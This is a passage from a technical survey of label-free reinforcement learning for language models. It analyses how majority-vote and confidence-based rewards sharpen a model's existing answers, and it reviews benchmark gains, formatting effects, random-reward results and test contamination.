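Access to probabilities is rarely an obstacle, because anyone who can update a model's weights can also read its logits. The need for many samples is only a small obstacle. Shafayat and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with an answer key typically uses 16 to 64 rollouts per problem anyway, so voting adds no computation. Voting does rule out very small groups, where the most frequent answer may be an accident of sampling. The probability-based methods need a group only to compare scores, and EM-RL uses only four rollouts.

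Voting is limited mainly by its need for an extractable answer. Correct programs for the same task rarely have identical text, so Agarwal and colleagues could not run their voting baseline on code, and Prabhudesai and colleagues note that voting cannot handle long free-form responses. But Zhao and colleagues could train with Intuitor on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, using the same reward as for mathematics and changing only settings such as the number of rollouts (14 instead of 7) and the learning rate.

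## Theory: why rewarding confidence strengthens what the model already believes

Internal rewards are computed from the model's current probabilities or samples, so each update also changes the rewards at the next step. He et al. analysed where this loop leads. Their clearest result is for the majority-vote reward on a single problem, and it starts from the RLVR objective with the vote in place of the answer key.

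### Each full update multiplies the odds

Suppose the reward $r(x,y)$ stays fixed for a moment. The distribution over rollouts that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model is a reweighted copy of the reference model:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, rewrite the objective. For any distribution $\pi$,

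$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at $\pi^*$.

With the majority-vote reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^{1/\beta}$ for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 1 for the others. If $p$ is the majority answer's total probability before the update and $p'$ its probability afterwards, then

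$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An update that goes all the way to the optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. He and colleagues then use the updated model as the reference for the next update, so the odds grow by the same factor each time.

With $\beta=1$ the factor is 2.72. Here is a problem on which the majority answer starts with a share of 0.40 and the runner-up with 0.30:

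| Full updates | Majority answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

This calculation does not use the correct answer. Three updates raise the chance that a single rollout is right from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is correct, but lower it from 30% to 3% if the runner-up is correct.

### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

He and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this into a limit. Each training step samples $N$ rollouts, finds the most frequent answer, and makes one update with the majority-vote reward. The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. The conclusion is that the share converges geometrically to 1, at rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, and that the model converges to

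$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\pi^{(k)}(y|x) = \begin{cases}\pi^{(0)}(y|x)\,/\,p^{(0)} & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the majority answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The limit is the starting model restricted to the rollouts that end in its original majority answer. Only the final answer is deterministic, although He et al. describe the limit itself as deterministic. The majority rollouts keep their relative probabilities, so if the model had fifty ways of reaching a majority answer of 42, it still has all fifty.

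A share that rises at every step need not converge to 1. It could go from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on, with each increase half the previous one, and never reach 0.50. The proof in the paper's appendix models a real training step as covering a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the full update. It excludes cases like this one, where $\eta$ shrinks towards zero, by requiring $\eta$ to stay above some fixed positive minimum.

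The stronger condition is enough, although the published proof needs a small repair. Write $\varepsilon = 1-p$ for the remaining gap and $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$. One step gives

$$\varepsilon_{k+1} = \varepsilon_k\left(1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right)$$

The bracket must stay below some constant less than 1. He et al. bound it by replacing the fraction with its value at $p=1$, but that is the fraction's largest value, so their inequality is reversed. Using the fraction's value at the starting share gives a valid bound, because the share never falls. With $\beta=1$ and a starting share of 0.40, the fraction is at least 0.41, so each step removes at least 41% of the gap if $\eta=1$ and at least 4.1% if $\eta=0.1$.

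The rate $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only to full updates, and only once the gap is small. With $\beta=1$, raising the share from 0.40 to above 0.90 takes three full updates, or 33 steps with $\eta=0.1$.

Real training may not keep $\eta$ above a fixed minimum near the end. GRPO's advantages are zero when all the rollouts in a group agree. At a share of 0.99, a group of eight agrees 92% of the time, so most visits to the problem change nothing. The share can still approach 1, but probably at a slower rate than the theorem's.

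The assumption of a stable majority is less reliable when the vote is close. If a problem has two possible answers with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, a majority vote among seven rollouts picks the less likely answer 39% of the time. A full update with $\beta=1$ would then raise that answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.69, making it the favourite in later votes. On closely divided problems, luck early in training helps decide which answer wins.

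He and colleagues tested both assumptions on four problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer to each problem began with a share between 7% and 15% and never changed. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50. This supports convergence, but not a constant rate. The majority answer's odds grew about 1.5-fold between steps 10 and 15 and 7- to 11-fold between steps 15 and 20, whereas a constant $\eta$ would make them grow fastest at the start. The test is weak evidence about closely divided problems, because a vote among 1,024 rollouts is much steadier than the vote among eight in the team's ordinary runs.

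### A fixed reference model, or no penalty at all

The derivation resets the reference model to the current model after every update. RLVR usually penalizes drift from one fixed reference model, and in that case the sharpening stops one full update away from the starting model, however long training continues. A share that starts at 0.40 ends at 0.64 with $\beta=1$, at 0.83 with $\beta=0.5$, and at 0.99 with $\beta=0.2$.

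A fixed reference could therefore prevent full sharpening, but only with a heavy penalty. He and colleagues added a KL penalty to majority voting with $\beta = 0.005$. At that setting, the odds of the majority answer can grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, about $10^{87}$, before the penalty balances the reward, so the answer's probability ends up practically at 1. GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward difference between majority rollouts and the others. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, and the team's default settings don't include it.

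Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, analyse majority voting without the penalty. Their paper introduces CoVo, which rewards rollouts whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer, and uses the analysis to argue against plain voting. Their proposition is that gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up earning full reward for it.

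The proof shows that the answer's log-probability rises at every step and cannot exceed zero, and concludes that it reaches zero. This has the same gap as the main statement of Theorem 1, because a rising, bounded sequence may converge to a limit below its bound. The gap can be closed in the paper's simplified model, which gives every possible answer its own adjustable logit. If $p$ is the answer's probability, a small step with learning rate $\lambda$ raises $\log p$ by at least about $\lambda\,p\,(1-p)^2$. Because $p$ keeps rising, with a constant learning rate this increase can shrink to zero only as $p$ approaches 1, so $p$ cannot converge to a lower value. The increase is also small when $p$ is small, which fits the slow start and later burst of growth on He and colleagues' four problems.

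The repaired proposition still assumes that every vote picks the most likely answer, so it has the same difficulty as Theorem 1 with closely divided problems.

### From votes to token probabilities

He and colleagues extend the argument to certainty rewards by writing each reward in terms of a cross-entropy, $H(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log\pi(v)$. Here $\pi$ is the model's distribution over tokens or answers, and $q$ is an anchor distribution that differs between methods:

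| Reward | Anchor $q$ | The reward rises when the cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | All weight on the winning answer | Falls |
| Log-probability of the rollout | All weight on each token drawn | Falls |
| Token-level entropy | The model's own distribution | Falls |
| Self-certainty | Uniform over the vocabulary | Rises |

For the three rewards that rise as the cross-entropy falls, they sketch a proof from a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity, which means that if one rollout is more probable than another, it earns a higher reward. A full update multiplies the ratio of the more probable rollout's probability to the other's by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The more probable rollout therefore becomes even more probable relative to the other, and its advantage in reward persists or grows.

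When the reward is the average log-probability per token and the current model is the reference, the full update raises the probability of each rollout to the power $1+1/(\beta T)$, where $T$ is its length in tokens, and rescales the results to sum to one. For $T=500$ and $\beta=0.005$, the exponent is 1.4. If one rollout of this length starts out twice as likely as another, it is 2.6 times as likely after one update, 3.9 times after two and 6.7 times after three. The logarithm of this ratio grows by 40% with each update, so the sharpening speeds up, whereas under voting each full update adds the same amount to the log-odds.

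However, the monotonicity property fails for rewards averaged over tokens when rollouts differ in length. The padded solution in the previous section had more total entropy than the plain one but less on average. Similarly, a longer rollout can have a lower total log-probability but a higher average, and training would then favour the less likely text. This reward still pushes the model towards text whose tokens it predicts confidently, but that doesn't necessarily strengthen its existing preferences between answers.

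The property does hold for RLSC, which uses the probability of the whole rollout as its reward, but the differences in reward are tiny. Texts of several hundred tokens typically have probabilities below $10^{-20}$, so $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ is practically 1. The update would change almost nothing unless the training algorithm rescaled the rewards. He et al. call the argument a sketch that needs further technical conditions, and they work through the reward gap only for rollout probability and majority voting.

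They leave self-certainty out of the sketch because a rollout that the model is unlikely to write can still pass through sharply peaked distributions. For self-certainty, they derive the optimum of a single update, which multiplies each rollout's probability by $e^{\mathrm{SC}(y)/\beta}$, and argue that this optimum favours peaked distributions. But self-certainty can be higher for a distribution split evenly between two tokens than for one with a clear favourite, as in the earlier four-token example. The argument that training must converge on a single answer is therefore much weaker for Intuitor than for voting.

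### False majorities and sampling noise

Under voting, sharpening does harm when the pseudo-label is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trace wrong pseudo-labels to two causes. In a false majority, the model's most probable answer is wrong. With sampling noise, the rollouts happen to favour an answer other than the model's most probable one.

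They analyse problems with two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of rollouts, so that a vote cannot tie. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that the vote picks the less probable answer. The probability $U$ of a wrong pseudo-label is then exactly

$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

If the most probable answer is right, $U=V$, and noise is the only source of error. If it is wrong, $U=1-V$, and noise is the only way for the right answer to win the vote. When each rollout is right with probability $\rho$, a standard concentration bound limits the noise:

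$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

If each rollout is right 60% of the time, this bound puts the chance of a wrong pseudo-label at no more than 28.4% with 63 rollouts and 0.6% with 255. If each rollout is right only 40% of the time, the chance is at least 71.6% with 63 rollouts and 99.4% with 255. The bound is loose, and a normal approximation gives about 95% for the 40% problem with 63 rollouts. With seven rollouts, the exact figure is 71%. More rollouts make the vote a more reliable measure of which answer the model favours, so on this problem they make the pseudo-label more likely to be wrong.

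As the number of rollouts grows, the average error rate of the pseudo-labels across a set of problems approaches the fraction of false majorities. Wang and colleagues also bound the error of a model that learns from these labels. Their bound includes the fraction of false majorities as a separate term, which does not shrink with more rollouts or more problems.

Their analysis holds the model fixed during each update. Combining it with the sharpening result shows what happens over several updates. On the 40% problem, a full update with $\beta=1$ towards the wrong answer cuts the right answer's share from 0.40 to 0.20. By the bound, the chance of another wrong pseudo-label with 63 rollouts is then above 99.99%, so sampling noise is very unlikely to correct the error.

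The threshold of one half applies when there are only two possible answers. When the wrong rollouts are spread over many answers, the outcome depends on the difference in frequency between the right answer and the most common wrong one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that false majorities are generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. A vote share of 0.9 looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. They therefore designed their training method to address sampling noise, by making smaller updates on problems where the vote is close.

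### What full sharpening would do to calibration

The following example is an inference from the theory, since none of these papers covers what the sharpening result implies for calibration. Confidence in an answer is its vote share among the rollouts. On each of ten problems, the top answer has a share of 0.7. It is right on seven problems, and on the other three the right answer has the remaining 0.3.

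This model starts out perfectly calibrated. Of 100 rollouts, ten per problem, 70 give an answer with a share of 0.7, and 49 of these (70%) are right. The other 30 give an answer with a share of 0.3, and nine of these (30%) are right. The ECE is 0, and single-sample accuracy, the chance that one rollout is right, is 58%. Full updates with $\beta=1$ change this as follows:

| Full updates | Share of top answer | Single-sample accuracy | ECE | AUROC over rollouts |
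|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 58% | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 65% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 68% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 70% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the limit, every rollout gives the top answer with a confidence of 1, and the model is right on seven problems out of ten. Single-sample accuracy has risen by 12 points and the ECE by 0.30. Discrimination is gone because wrong answers now have the same confidence as right ones. The vote shares no longer help a user identify the three wrong answers, as they did to some extent at the start.

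Accuracy improves here because single rollouts come to match the majority vote, which was already right on 70% of the problems. The final ECE equals the fraction of problems where the majority answer is wrong, whatever the starting shares were.

Calibration can improve at first, though. Suppose the top answer is right on 70% of problems but starts with a share of only 0.40, so the model is underconfident. Three full updates with $\beta=1$ raise the share to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93. The gap between the top answer's confidence and its accuracy shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06, then widens to 0.13 and 0.23. Training could therefore improve an underconfident model's calibration early on and make the model overconfident if it continues.

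The prediction applies only to vote share. The limit in Theorem 1 keeps every wording that leads to the majority answer, so confidence measured from token probabilities could change much less. The theorem also does not directly imply anything about the percentages a model states when asked how sure it is.

### Where the per-problem theory falls short

Theorem 1 treats each problem separately, but every update changes weights that the model uses for all problems. He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards from those votes, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. They present this result as confirmation that the predicted optimum is reachable. But a model that always gave the starting model's majority answers would still get some problems right,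 so the updates must have done damage that the formula leaves out.

The effect between problems can also be beneficial. Under the theorem, a trained model's single-sample accuracy on its training problems cannot exceed the majority-vote accuracy of the model it started from. He and colleagues checked this by running TTRL for 100 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, the majority answer among 1,024 samples was right on 37.3% of the problems for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for the 7B version. After training, single-sample accuracy was 48.9% and 68.1%. The gains are only three or four problems for the smaller model and about five for the larger one, but they mean that some correct answers that started in the minority overtook the majority answer. In that case, the final ECE could be lower than the fraction of problems whose majority answer was wrong at the start.

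## Short training runs: how much accuracy improves, and why

Sharpening improves accuracy when the answers a model is most confident in are right more often than its average answer. The first experiments with internal rewards, in 2025, often found gains close to those from training with an answer key. The cause of these gains is hard to establish, because models can improve just by learning to finish their answers properly, and some improve even when the rewards are random.

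### Gains on problems outside the training set

Zhao and colleagues ran Intuitor for one pass through the 7,500 MATH training problems, which took 58 updates. They started from Qwen2.5 base models, which have had pretraining but not the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. For comparison, they ran GRPO at the same settings with the answer key and with a majority-vote reward. These are the scores of the three-billion-parameter model, in percent:

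| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a given program's output. On MATH500, training with Intuitor raised accuracy by 6.8 points and training with the answer key raised it by 9.2, a difference of 12 problems out of 500. The settings matter about as much as the reward, since Intuitor reached 64.4% with 14 rollouts per problem instead of seven.

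All of Intuitor's gain in mathematics came in the first ten updates. At that point the model scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly more than at the end of the run. GRPO with the answer key scored 59.6% and 75.8% after ten updates, but it kept improving.

Intuitor's improvement in programming is more surprising because the model trained only on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to a reward that covers the whole solution, not only the final answer. But Intuitor's advantage over GRPO disappeared in larger models. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.6% to 19.0% with Intuitor and 20.0% with GRPO. The 14-billion-parameter version, the largest they tested, went from 22.0% to 30.0% with Intuitor and 29.6% with GRPO. On MATH500, the 14-billion-parameter version went from 67.4% to 77.0% with Intuitor and 75.8% with GRPO.

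Agarwal and colleagues used more data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 unlabelled mathematics problems and another seven-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming problems. Besides EM-RL, they tested EM-FT, in which the model writes one solution per problem and gradient descent directly lowers that solution's token-level entropy.

| Training | Labels | MATH-500 | Mean of five maths benchmarks | Mean of two coding benchmarks |
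|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.8 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 71.8 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 73.0 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | No | 67.2 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL, sequence version | No | 67.2 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL, token version | No | 70.8 | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Vote-share reward | No | 73.2 | 40.7 | – |

The token version of EM-RL came within about one point of RLOO on both averages. EM-FT achieved most of the gain in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation, but its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 18.4% to 17.2%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this benchmark's regularly updated problems may differ from the model's pretraining data. If the validation set for early stopping had answers, labels helped to choose the stopping point even in the label-free runs.

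The third method, EM-INF, involves no training. Before the model writes each token, the software adjusts the logits directly, taking 5 to 15 gradient steps to lower the entropy, down to a fixed floor. The most likely token stays the most likely, and the model chooses other tokens less often. On the five mathematics benchmarks, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's average accuracy from 44.2% to 46.4%. Always choosing the most likely token gave 45.1%.

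Agarwal and colleagues trained models of up to eight billion parameters but tried EM-INF on a 32-billion-parameter model. EM-INF raised that model's score on the main problems of SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, from 4.6% to 10.7%, above the 9.2% they list for GPT-4o. Each problem is worth about 1.5 points, so the gain is about four problems.

### Gains on the training problems themselves

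RENT and TTRL mostly trained models on the test questions, without the answers. This is reasonable if the goal is to solve a particular set of questions, but the scores do not show how the model would do on new ones.

Prabhudesai and colleagues used RENT to train six instruction-tuned models, the largest with eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME 2024. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training problems, five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less, while Mistral-7B went from 38.1% to 49.2%. Some models had little room to improve on GSM8K, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 74.5% and gained only 0.3 points. It gained 4.9 points on MATH500, where it trained on the test questions.

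Zuo and colleagues reported larger gains and tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AMC is an American school competition easier than AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. For comparison, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test questions with the correct answers, and TTRL's accuracy came close to that run's. To check whether TTRL had only fitted the questions it trained on, they tested each trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the other benchmarks, where it also improved.

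### Better reasoning or better-formed answers

Zhao and colleagues argue that Intuitor teaches models to reason more explicitly. They trained a model on programming problems and examined its outputs for ten LiveCodeBench questions at successive stages of training. The model first learned to produce valid code and later began to write out its reasoning before the code.

In one example, the three-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics returned the prompt's placeholder comment, "YOUR CODE HERE", before training and after 10 and 20 updates. It attempted a solution at update 30 and had a correct one at update 40. The early part of this sequence looks more like learning to answer at all than learning to program better, because returning the placeholder scores zero however well a model can program. In other examples, the model trained with the answer key also returned the placeholder, which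 may be why GRPO's score on LiveCodeBench did not rise.

Many of the starting scores in these papers understate what the models could already do. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K in the chat format, where it tended to write repetitive nonsense. Intuitor raised the score to 71.1%, and GRPO with the answer key raised it to 74.7%. The 58 training updates probably didn't teach the model arithmetic. On MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects and the only benchmark that Zhao and colleagues ran without the chat format, the model scored 29.7% before Intuitor and 31.0% after. Training on mathematics might not help much with other subjects anyway, but the model could clearly answer some questions before training.

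Before training, Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% on the competition problems of MATH500 but only 48.0% on the school problems of GSM8K, which makes little sense as a measure of mathematical ability. After training with Intuitor, it scored 83.4% on MATH500 and 86.4% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B had a different fault. Before training, it would solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one.

Something similar probably lies behind part of TTRL's gains. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately:

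| Difficulty level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens per answer before | Tokens per answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 1,751 | 985 |

Before training, the model did about as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest. Its answers to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072, so it probably ran out of space on many of them. After training, its answers were much shorter, and it did far better on the easiest problems than on the hardest, as expected. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge. This is also consistent with the model learning to stop sooner, which only helps on problems it can otherwise solve.

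Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tried to separate improvements in reasoning from improvements in following instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the MATH training problems with self-certainty, token-level entropy or average log-probability per token as the reward. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined. To measure reasoning on its own, they counted wrong answers whether or not the format was correct. They concluded that the early improvement came mainly from following instructions better, and that reasoning had improved only a little.

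Prabhudesai and colleagues tested the formatting explanation directly. They trained the same six models with a reward of 1 for putting the answer in the required format and 0 otherwise. Averaging their results over the six models gives:

| Benchmark | Before | Format reward | RENT | Share of RENT's gain matched by the format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 30% |
| MATH500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 38% |
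| AMC | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 45% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 | 44% |
| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 66% |

The format reward achieved between a third and two thirds of RENT's gain on most benchmarks. Prabhudesai and colleagues take the rest as evidence that the model learns to reason better. But the format reward checks only the form of the final answer, so some of the rest could come from other improvements in presentation, such as less rambling or fewer responses that get cut off.

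Gains in models that already write complete solutions are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had already been trained extensively in long reasoning, and TTRL still raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.7% to 69.2%. That is about five more problems out of 30, and the model had practised on all 30. Voting could produce such a gain by making the model give its most common answers more consistently, as the sharpening theory predicts. Whether this counts as better reasoning depends partly on the definition. The model solves more problems per attempt, but the experiment doesn't show that it can solve new kinds of problem.

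### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. They reported these gains on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| Reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

On this model and benchmark, random rewards produced 79% of the gain from majority voting, so most of the improvement would have happened without any information from the vote. The vote may have contributed the remaining 5.7 points.

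Random rewards should have no effect on average, since good and bad rollouts are equally likely to get positive advantages. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the accuracy gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the rollout. With the usual setting, a positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

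If a token starts with a probability of 0.90, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can't exceed 1/0.90, or 1.11, so the upper limit never applies. The lower limit applies once the probability falls below 0.72. Repeated updates on the same rollouts can therefore raise this token's probability without restriction, but the lower limit restricts how far they can reduce it. A token that starts at 0.10 is limited in both directions, at 0.12 and 0.08. Coin-toss rewards can thus make a model more likely to write what it already writes with high probability. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to correlate with better answers.

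*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy and makes outputs more deterministic, so a model can sharpen without any confidence reward. Rising confidence during label-free training may therefore come from clipping rather than the internal reward, and an experiment needs a random-reward run to separate the two effects. Chen et al. also find that lowering entropy is not enough to improve accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the gains from EM-FT, which only lowers entropy, unless those gains depend on the particular model.

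The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% over five benchmarks before training. Random rewards raised the average to 52.8%, Intuitor to 55.5%, TTRL to 55.9% and RENT to 57.7%. RENT's gain was almost three times that of random rewards. The random-reward scores were within 0.4 points of the format-reward scores on every benchmark, so the format reward's gain on this model may have had little to do with formatting.

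Zhao and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen2.5-3B, whose performance fell sharply under random rewards in the chat format. This makes random rewards a poor explanation for Intuitor's gains on that model.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, notes that random rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. It leaves the cause open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. It also describes a third position, that the clipping effect is too small to matter and the strength of the starting model determines the outcome.

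*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that the starting model matters. Two starting versions of OLMo-2 changed by different amounts when trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. The results also depended on whether the training prompts contained a mathematical instruction or only random tokens. On this account, the prompt draws out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

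If so, a better prompt might achieve much of the same improvement without training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, a "spurious prompt" improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after comparing their scores with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that before a paper claims better reasoning, the trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few worked examples.

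### Test problems in the pretraining data

Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during pretraining. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models 60% of each MATH-500 problem. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen2.5 models were released.

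This affects several of the headline results, because Agarwal et al., Zuo et al., and Shao et al. all used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported results on MATH-500. But memorization alone does not explain why accuracy rises during training, since the model had already memorized the problems before training began. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

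In reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that Wu and colleagues found contamination only in evaluation sets such as MATH500. Chen et al. regard their training data as clean because none of their datasets appears in the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This answers the suspicion that the model had memorized its training problems, but recall could still inflate scores on MATH500, whatever data Chen et al. train on. They also acknowledge that the official Qwen2.5-Math report mentions possible contamination, because the training and test problems of MATH are so similar.

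Llama-3.1-8B offers a cleaner test because it could reconstruct so few of the problems. Three teams trained its instruction-tuned version and reported MATH-500:

| Method | Training problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-RL, sequence version | 35,000 others, no labels | 40.6 | 41.6 |
| RLOO | The same 35,000, with labels | 40.6 | 52.0 |
| RENT | The test problems, no labels | 49.6 | 54.8 |
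| TTRL | The test problems, no labels | 48.6 | 63.7 |

Contamination can hardly explain TTRL's gain of 15.1 points with Llama. EM-RL gained only one point with Llama, while training with labels on the same problems gained 11.4. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviours that Qwen models start with, which would make its confidence a less reliable reward. They also saw no benefit from training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict individual people's values, where accuracy was 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after it.

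Zhao and colleagues had more success outside the Qwen family. Intuitor raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH, while training with the answer key raised it to 49.4%. OLMo-2-7B rose from 30.2% to 37.2% with Intuitor and to 37.4% with the answer key. They cite OLMo-2's public training data in response to the concern about contamination, though public data only makes it possible to search for the test problems. Still, a seven-point gain that nearly matches training with the answer key is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen.

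### Why instruction-tuned models gain less

Zhang and colleagues found that their rewards improved base models but did little for instruction-tuned ones, and sometimes made them worse. They attribute the difference to policy entropy, the average token-level entropy of a model's own outputs on a set of problems. Base models usually start with higher policy entropy than instruction-tuned models of the same family, so training has more uncertainty to remove.

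To test this, they built intermediate models by mixing the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = r\,\theta_{\text{instruct}} + (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

They trained models with different values of $r$ between 0 and 1, using self-certainty as the reward, and report that the results support their explanation. But a mixture with more of the instruction-tuned model has lower entropy and probably also follows instructions better, so it is hard to tell from this test whether entropy or instruction following limits the gain. The two may be closely connected, since a model that is unsure whether to answer a question, repeat it or move on to another one has high entropy for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

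All six of RENT's models were instruction-tuned and all improved on MATH500, which seems to contradict this finding, but they probably improved because they trained on the test questions. On GSM8K, where they trained on separate problems, five of the six barely improved. The instruction-tuned Llama models fit the same pattern, gaining one point with EM-RL and four with Intuitor on separate problems. Practising on a fixed set of questions lets a model settle on its preferred answer to each one, even if it already formats its answers well.

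Instruction tuning might also provide much of the accuracy that base models gain from label-free training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.4% on MATH-500 after TTRL trained it on those questions. The published instruction-tuned version, before any label-free training, scored 83.4% in tests by Prabhudesai and colleagues and 79.2% in tests by Agarwal and colleagues. The prompts and sampling settings differed, so the exact match is a coincidence, but on this benchmark TTRL raised the base model only to about the level of the existing instruction-tuned version.

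## Long training runs: accuracy rises, then falls

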